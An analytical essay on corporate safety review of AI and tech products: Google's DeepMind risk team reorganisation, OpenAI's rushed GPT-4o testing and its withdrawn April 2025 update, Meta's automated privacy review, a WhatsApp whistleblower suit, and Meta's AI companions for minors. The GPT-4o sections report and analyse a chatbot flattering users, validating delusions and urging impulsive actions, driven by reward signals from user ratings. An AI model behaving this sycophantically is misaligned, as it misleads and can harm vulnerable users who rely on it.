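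In August 2026, Google decided to move about 90 people who assess its models' risks out of DeepMind and into global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder for them to see what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

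Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said the team would keep its remit, staff numbers and access to DeepMind (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT).

The staff's worry about access is reasonable, since Pichai had moved responsible-AI teams into DeepMind two years earlier to bring them closer to the models. The effect on independence is less certain, because a reviewer in global affairs does not report to the manager whose model is late but does work in a division whose job includes defending Google to governments. The Responsible Innovation team was also in global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Being separate from the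 product managers did not protect its reviewers' recommendation on Bard, because the pressure to launch came from the chief executive.

Google still holds models back. At the end of September 2026, it said it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and give it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, so that hackers could not misuse it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that such a model "requires a phased approach". Google made this choice even though competition was at least as intense as in 2023. But large-scale hacking is the kind of severe danger that Google's safety framework covers. A reviewer who found that a chatbot gave bad diving advice would probably have a harder time delaying its launch.

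## OpenAI's GPT-4o launches, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became the default model in ChatGPT. Some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by its leaders. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts about the new version, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI has acknowledged that it knew of these doubts and gave more weight to favourable data from users, whereas the executives who approved Bard may never have seen their reviewers' recommendation.

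### One week of testing in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then a new set of rules for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack. The Washington Post reported (July 2024, reprinted in the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed these checks into one week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the events anonymously.

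OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and it committed to allowing more time in future. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". The team had started rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and had evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

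In April, the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because leaders could respond to a bad result without moving the date. It also makes the party invitations look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to have something to launch either way.

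But the plan depended on someone recognising an alarming result in time. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Someone would probably still have noticed a clear failure, but a tester who needed three more days to find out whether an ambiguous result was dangerous would have had much less chance of changing the launch.

Employees expected the model to pass, so the episode is better evidence of how OpenAI treated its new procedure than of a dangerous release. Others had similar complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates.

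### How the April 2025 update changed the model

A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering them.

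OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. To make an update, it fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal answers, then uses *reinforcement learning*. In this step, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The weight OpenAI gives each signal therefore affects how the finished model behaves.

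The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified reward shows how this can happen:

reward = Q + w × F

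Suppose an answer's score is Q + wF, where Q is the primary signal's rating, F is the rating from user feedback, and w is the weight on that feedback. A frank answer has Q = 8 and F = 6, while a flattering one has Q = 6 and F = 8. If w is 0.5, the frank answer scores 11 and the flattering one 10, so training favours frankness. If w is 1.5, the frank answer scores 17 and the flattering one 18, so training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's system is far more complicated, but a change in weights alone can reverse which answer scores higher.

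Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. An engineer who tested only the thumbs-up signal could therefore have honestly reported good results, and the fault might have appeared only in the combined model.

### What the testers said

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check on the combined model.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
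| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in long sessions with experienced model designers | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small number of users liked the new version and how they used it | Favourable |

OpenAI treated poor results on safety evaluations as grounds for blocking a launch, but it used its tests for faults such as deception and made-up facts more to track progress. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage it. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

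*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the testers in more detail. Staff called the leading candidate HH. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language.

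The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but the formal test results mentioned only tone. In that case, the people deciding on the launch may have read a weaker warning than the testers could have given them. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

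OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the other results were positive. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who gave final approval. A change in tone would not normally have gone through OpenAI's formal approval chain for severe risks.

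### Why users' approval could not reveal the fault

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new version of a product while others keep the old one, then compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the product. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These comparisons are a good way to find out whether people like a new version, but they can favor a flattering one because people usually like flattery.

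A favourable result is therefore weak evidence against sycophancy and may even be evidence for it. Suppose testers have called 100 updates slightly off, and 30 of them really are too flattering. If users prefer the new version in 90% of the flattering updates and 60% of the others, the A/B test will favour 27 flattering updates and 42 sound ones. Flattering updates then make up 39% of those that passed, compared with 30% before the test. With these invented figures, good user ratings should have made a manager more worried about flattery.

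The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both relied partly on the same thumbs-up data. If users overrate agreeable answers, training will produce more of them and the A/B test will score them highly. The testers' judgement was subjective, but it didn't depend on those ratings.

Rare harm is hard to detect in a small test too. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000 people, that would be seven. An update that doubled the number to 14 would be very harmful, but a difference of seven people could easily be due to chance. OpenAI wasn't looking for signs of psychological distress in April 2025 anyway. Its investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

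Return visits can also be a misleading measure of success. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people already struggling may have used it more. In either case, a rise in daily use could include people who were getting worse.

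OpenAI's reasons for launching were understandable. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, and testers who have spent months with one version may dislike any change. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how reliable their instincts were.

But OpenAI could have investigated the objection before deciding whether to act on it. The testers' complaint was fairly specific, and someone could have checked it in a few days by giving HH a list of bad ideas and counting how many it praised. After the release, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Neither account mentions a deadline, like the one in May 2024, that would have made a few days' delay a problem.

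### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

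OpenAI responded quickly, but a great many people could have used HH in those few days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

The public may have noticed what the A/B test didn't detect because people compared their answers online. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may simply be pleased, but they have more reason to doubt the praise after seeing that ChatGPT also praised a stranger's plan to sell soggy cereal.

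The withdrawal was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI wrote that users now had a version with "more balanced responses". That version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The company had again put measurable improvements ahead of a known behaviour problem, this time after the problem had become public.

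### Harm to users

Altman also received warnings from outside the company. In March 2025, he and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded the emails to several senior staff and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The warnings reached OpenAI's leaders without passing through its hierarchy, but the company still released HH a month later.

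Some employees had worried about such risks for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others at the company argued that adults should be free to use companion chatbots as they wished. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

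The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that the danger was serious, but not how much of it the model caused, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of illness, but that estimate doesn't distinguish between causes either.

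The April update, HH, can explain only a small part of this harm. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. HH came out near the end of April, so it can't have prompted those conversations. The broader problem was a series of updates, including the version OpenAI returned to, that made ChatGPT more agreeable and increased its use.

### What the courts have decided

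Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, in the first case of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in court that it was not responsible for his death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT, violated its terms of service and ignored several requests to seek help, as Malik reported in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

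By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 such cases together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In a central dispute, the families argue that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

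*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to keep users hooked through sycophantic conversations. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several families, says that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market while "bypassing meaningful safety testing". Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October 2026 that also cite sycophancy and insufficient testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

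The published evidence supports a narrower version of these claims. OpenAI hurried its tests in 2024 but completed them. In 2025, it chose a version that brought users back more often and overrode testers who thought it was too eager to please. This does not show that anyone set out to create a sycophantic chatbot, and OpenAI says the behaviour was unintended. Its internal launch records could show whether anyone did, if they come out in court.

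The rulings so far have been procedural. In April 2026, a federal judge let a suit proceed over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of a related one in state court, but the judge considered the two different enough to proceed at the same time, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not rule on whether GPT-4o had caused either death. In the Raine case, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge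 maps path forward*, reported in July that the litigation could last for years.

### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it reviews updates:

- It would formally treat behaviour problems, including made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would give more weight to expert testers in the final decision.
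- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most for testers. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, Model Behavior's objection to HH could have been enough to stop the release. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether an objection was serious enough, or whether testers could block a launch themselves. If the people responsible for the product's growth still decide, testers can only advise, though they can now cite a written commitment.

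Little public evidence shows whether OpenAI has applied the rule. The Astra pause followed from a written cybersecurity threshold, not from a tester's judgement about behaviour. If OpenAI delayed a launch over a model's personality, the public might never learn of it, so the lack of a known example doesn't prove that the company has ignored its promise.

The models did improve. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI's release of a safer model that some customers liked less is modest evidence that the company was giving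 model behaviour more weight in its decisions.

The pressure to increase use soon returned. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to the Times. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman also said that month that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. That choice need not be dangerous if the safeguards work. But a tester who thought the next version was too eager to please would have had to say so while the company was trying to meet a growth target.

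## Meta's privacy review and its automation

Since 2020, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to review the privacy risks of new products. A launch review required by a regulator is harder to abolish than a voluntary one, such as OpenAI's review of GPT-4o updates, which follows rules that OpenAI wrote and can change. But in 2025 Meta began to automate most of its reviews.

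### What the settlement requires

The FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking a 2012 privacy order. Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept new rules, without admitting or denying the accusations. A federal judge approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC, and the rules last at least 20 years.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces or changes a product that uses personal data. The review must cover the privacy risks, the safeguards against them, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must also record the result, such as approval, approval on condition that the team adds safeguards, or rejection.

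A product with a material privacy risk needs a longer written report, called a Privacy Review Statement. This applies, for example, to completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric data. The statement must cover:

- what data the product collects, and how Meta will use, keep and share it
- how users learn about this and consent to it
- the risks, and the safeguards against them
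- any other safeguard Meta knew of but did not adopt, and each reason for leaving it out

The last item helps reviewers most. If the assistant that gave out home addresses were a Meta product, and the product manager rejected a reviewer's proposal that it never store addresses, Meta would have to record the proposal and the reason for rejecting it. Google had no such duty when a director removed two reviewers' recommendation on Bard.

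Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and an outside assessor a summary of these statements, with the full texts attached. Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC each quarter and each year that the privacy programme complies in all material respects. He can base this on his own knowledge, certifications from staff and the summaries, so he can sign without reading the full statements.

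The outside assessor reports every two years on whether the programme works. An FTC official must approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. The assessor also meets a committee of independent directors each quarter without management present. Meta can remove its chief privacy officer for product only if a majority of that committee agrees. This gives the officer, who heads the reviewers, unusual protection from the chief executive, but managers can still reassign the reviewers themselves.

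The order requires a review but does not say that a person must carry it out, and it does not forbid Meta from launching a product that reviewers have rejected. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement because they doubted that it would effectively constrain Facebook, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission*.

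### How a product passed review

Meta gave its reviewers more power than the order required. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says that in 2024 privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive. A technical review then checked that engineers had made the changes the experts had agreed on.

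Reviewers therefore had blocking authority, but the product team could appeal. Allyn and Bond (2025) likewise reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, an article for the US broadcaster NPR, that updates could not go out to billions of users until risk assessors approved them.

Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month in 2024, or roughly 65 every working day. It had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, though not all of them were reviewers. At that volume, some reviews must have been brief. Outsiders have no figures for how many launches the reviewers changed or rejected.

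The first outside assessment was mixed. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021 and concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the FTC's later action, pointed out that the same assessment had found the key foundations in place, and that Meta already had plans to fix the gaps. Both can be true of a programme that was about a year old. The weaknesses date from when people did nearly all the reviewing, so human review should not be treated as a proven standard for automation to match.

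In 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to comply fully with the order and proposed stricter terms. Meta would have had to pause the launch of all new or modified products until an independent assessor was satisfied with its privacy programme, according to Fortune (2023). Meta rejected the allegations and went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. An appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 Meta was still arguing that only the federal court in Washington had authority over the settlement.

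### The questionnaire and the instant decision

Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The assessments covered privacy, harm to minors, and the spread of false or violent content.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists risk areas and requirements, which the team itself must verify it has met before launch. People no longer review every project by default, but they still review some, for instance if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. The product team decides whether to ask for a manual review.

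If automation had covered 90% of the 1,400 monthly reviews, people would have handled about 140 of them. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". The rollout sped up in April and May 2025.

Some current and former employees thought the automation would let more harm through. A former executive expected "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers' job was to foresee how things could go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the company did not primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".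 Meta says that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. Krieger had left three years earlier, so his description may be out of date, but it matches what developers at other companies have told researchers about rewards for shipping quickly.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

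The claim about low risk is plausible for most of the 90%, since a company that makes 1,400 changes a month must make many small ones. It is harder to accept for the whole plan, because the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for youth risk and AI safety, which don't sound low-risk, though it may not have done so. Meta also depends partly on the product team to tell it which projects are low-risk.

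Users in the European Union may have kept more protection than users elsewhere. An internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the EU.

### Fewer risk staff and a broader review

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, citing Business Insider, put the number at more than 100, while Shibu's (2025) *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* said the number was unspecified. Protti wrote in a memo that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process" and no longer needed as many roles. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* said the cuts affected product risk programme managers and shared services, among others.

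A cut of 100 would be about 3% of the 3,000 people who had worked mainly on privacy, so the cut left most of Meta's privacy staff in place. But Meta removed these jobs within about six months of expanding the automated system, which left little time to learn what the system missed.

By March 2026, Meta had turned its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review" that also covers safety and security. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI fills in parts of the forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. In most cases, AI does a "first pass", and experts double-check its work and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta aims to make manual processes the fallback.

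This sounds more cautious than the instant decisions of 2025, but Protti doesn't say whether an expert checks every result before launch or only a sample. He also gives no error rate to support his claim that the new system produces "dramatically better outcomes".

A later edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, online in August 2026, reports an average of 1,800 reviews a month, 29% more than in 2024. Most reviews rely on hundreds of reusable requirements, such as a rule that Meta must delete data within a certain time after a user asks. When an AI product doesn't fit any existing requirement, senior experts make the critical decisions, and Meta turns these into new requirements for later products.

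An engineer with an unusual AI product may therefore get more expert attention than one who changes an ordinary feature. The next team to build something similar may get much less, because the first decision has become a rule. That saves time if the products are alike. But two chat assistants can collect the same data under the same rules while only one of them repeats it to strangers. A mistake in the first decision would also carry over to every later product.

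The new edition also omits Meta's earlier statement that disputes could go up to the chief executive. That route may still exist, but if it doesn't, product teams and reviewers have lost a clear way to settle disagreements.

In October 2026, two Democratic senators began investigating allegations that Meta's AI smart glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that the company uses the images to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Meta says a light on the glasses shows people nearby when the glasses are recording, but the light would not show whether Meta trains AI on the images. Nobody has shown that automated review contributed to the alleged problems.

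### Relying on the team that wants to launch

The case for automation is strong when a risk is familiar. Software can compare a product with hundreds of privacy laws and apply the same rules consistently in every review. It can also check the product again after every change, which would be too expensive if people did it. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because "humans can only do so much", but she added that people must check the systems.

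Human reviewers, however, can ask about something the form leaves out. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues that assessing risk requires understanding who will use a product and whom it will affect, as well as its technical structure.

Whether automated or human review catches more serious faults depends on d, the share of those faults that product teams disclose in the questionnaire. Suppose the automated system catches 95% of disclosed faults and none of the others. Suppose also that a human reviewer, who is less consistent, catches 80% of disclosed faults but finds 40% of the others by asking questions.

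automated = 0.95d

human = 0.8d + 0.4(1 − d)

In an invented example, when teams disclose 90% of faults, the automated system catches about 86% of all faults and the human reviewer 76%. When teams disclose 60%, the automated system catches 57% and the human reviewer 64%. The two catch the same share when teams disclose about 73%. The example shows that a better AI model can't catch faults that teams don't disclose.

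A team can leave out a fault without being dishonest. It may not know that the assistant leaks addresses, or it may consider one leak in 2,000 tries too rare to mention. A reviewer who knew that language models can repeat personal data might ask how the team tested for this.

Meta's code scanning reduces this problem because it checks the code directly instead of relying on the team's description of the product. It should work well for finding faults such as storing data for too long. It would probably be less effective at finding faults that appear only in conversation with a model, including some of the behaviour of Meta's chatbots with minors.

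A sensible compromise would be to automate routine reviews but have someone outside the product team choose which projects get human review. Meta could also send a random 5% of projects to human reviewers before launch, about 90 a month at the 2026 volume. The reviewers would catch some faults, and the company would learn how many the automated system misses. Meta's audits may already do part of this, but auditors who only reread the questionnaire can't find what the team left out.

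The settlement does not seem to prevent automation. It requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of more efficient methods, and it requires the assessor to evaluate any safeguard that Meta revises. The assessor is probably better placed than any other outsider to judge whether the new system works. However, the assessments go to the FTC, which redacted much of what it cited from the 2021 assessment.

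### Attaullah Baig's lawsuit

A launch review can also miss risks in a product that is already running. Attaullah Baig, who worked at WhatsApp from 2021 to 2025 and says he was its head of security, alleges that internal testing showed engineers could "move or steal user data". He also alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to this data without proper oversight, according to Channels Television's *Ex-WhatsApp Executive Sues Meta Over Alleged Security Failures*. If Baig is right, Meta may have violated the FTC's order, which covers WhatsApp and allows only employees with a business need to access user data.

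Baig says he raised privacy and security concerns up to Zuckerberg. He later told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. He also told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Meta dismissed him about a month later, in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). CyberScoop gives the date as 11 April. Meta may have given him notice in February, with 11 April as his last day.

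In September 2025, Baig sued Meta, Zuckerberg and four current or former WhatsApp managers, including WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*). Meta denies the allegations and says it dismissed Baig for poor performance.

Baig's dismissal so soon after two reports to regulators looks suspicious. But he received a verbal warning on 22 November 2024. If Meta dismissed him in February, he told Zuckerberg about the SEC no earlier than December, after Meta had begun criticizing him. This sequence doesn't rule out retaliation, because Baig says Meta was also punishing him for his earlier internal warnings.

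The courts have not decided whether Baig or Meta is right about the data. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of financial wrongdoing, but allowed him to try again. Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged reporting violations of SEC rules, or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not concern internal accounting controls. An employee can therefore give a correct warning about users' privacy and still have no protection under this law.

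By late October 2026, Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about the reports he says the law protects, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Under that argument, employees who bypass the managers most likely to suppress a warning may later have to prove that those managers knew about it. If Meta wins on this point, the case could end without any court deciding whether 1,500 engineers had the access Baig described.

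## Meta's AI companions and minors

Disputes in Meta's privacy review could go up to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A dispute in early 2024 also seems to have reached him. It concerned Meta's *AI companions*, chatbots that people talk to for company, friendship or romance. Safety staff warned that the companions could have sexual conversations and objected to romantic ones involving under-18s. Internal messages attribute several decisions on the subject to Zuckerberg.

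The messages became public on 26 January 2026 through a lawsuit against Meta by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. His office obtained them through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and then chose which ones to file. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited, so the evidence about his decisions comes from what other people wrote.

### What staff wrote in early 2024

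The main messages appear in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

| Date | Writer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Offering adults romantic AI characters under 18 is not "advisable or defensible" |
| In reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, global head of safety | Safety staff should push to stop adults creating such characters, because "it sexualizes minors" |
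| February 2024 | An employee whose name the filing hides | Zuckerberg wants to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults using under-18 characters for romance |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to stress choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations |
| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls, and staff are working on romantic chatbots that under-18s may use |
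| No date reported | Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025 | Sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and a backlash is inevitable |

The messages concern two separate dangers. An adult could have a romantic conversation with a chatbot playing a teenager, and a real teenager could have one with any companion. The quoted warnings from Sinha and Davis were about the first danger. According to the February message, Zuckerberg agreed with them on this. Their warnings may have persuaded him, or he may already have held that view.

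Staff apparently got less of what they wanted for real teenagers. The limit in the February message covered explicit conversations with "at least" younger teenagers, which left room for romantic conversations and perhaps for explicit ones with older teenagers. Employees also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" for this, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had "pushed back stating Mark decision".

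That message is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because the employee was repeating what managers had said about him. A manager can end an argument by invoking the chief executive, and few employees can check the claim. Zuckerberg may have heard the full case for parental controls and rejected it, or he may have answered a brief question without knowing how strongly staff felt.

The meeting summary is better evidence that a staff proposal reached him. If he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", someone must have proposed something stricter. But the quoted remark about racier conversations concerned adults, so the summary does not show that he wanted to allow them for minors.

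### Two readings of the same messages

New Mexico alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He said even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

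Stone is right about those two limits, and the state's summary overstates the extent of the disagreement. But he did not address the parental controls in the replies that Reuters published. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports both that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors and that, according to the employees, he rejected a control that would have let parents prevent such conversations.

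Parties to a lawsuit file the messages that help their case, so the rest of Meta's records might include messages from safety staff who supported the launch, or a good explanation of why parental controls had to wait. This makes it hard to draw conclusions about Zuckerberg's reasons. The evidence that staff objected is stronger, because Stone disputed the state's interpretation of the messages but not that employees had written them. It is well established that senior safety staff raised concerns, and Zuckerberg probably wanted fewer restrictions than they did. The claim that he personally rejected parental controls remains an allegation based on second-hand accounts.

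There is a reasonable case for letting adults talk to a chatbot about sex, and a chief executive is entitled to allow it. But parental controls would have given families more choice without restricting adults, so the principles in the meeting summary don't explain why Meta would refuse them. Cost or a wish to keep teenagers using the product might explain a refusal, but the published messages don't include a reason.

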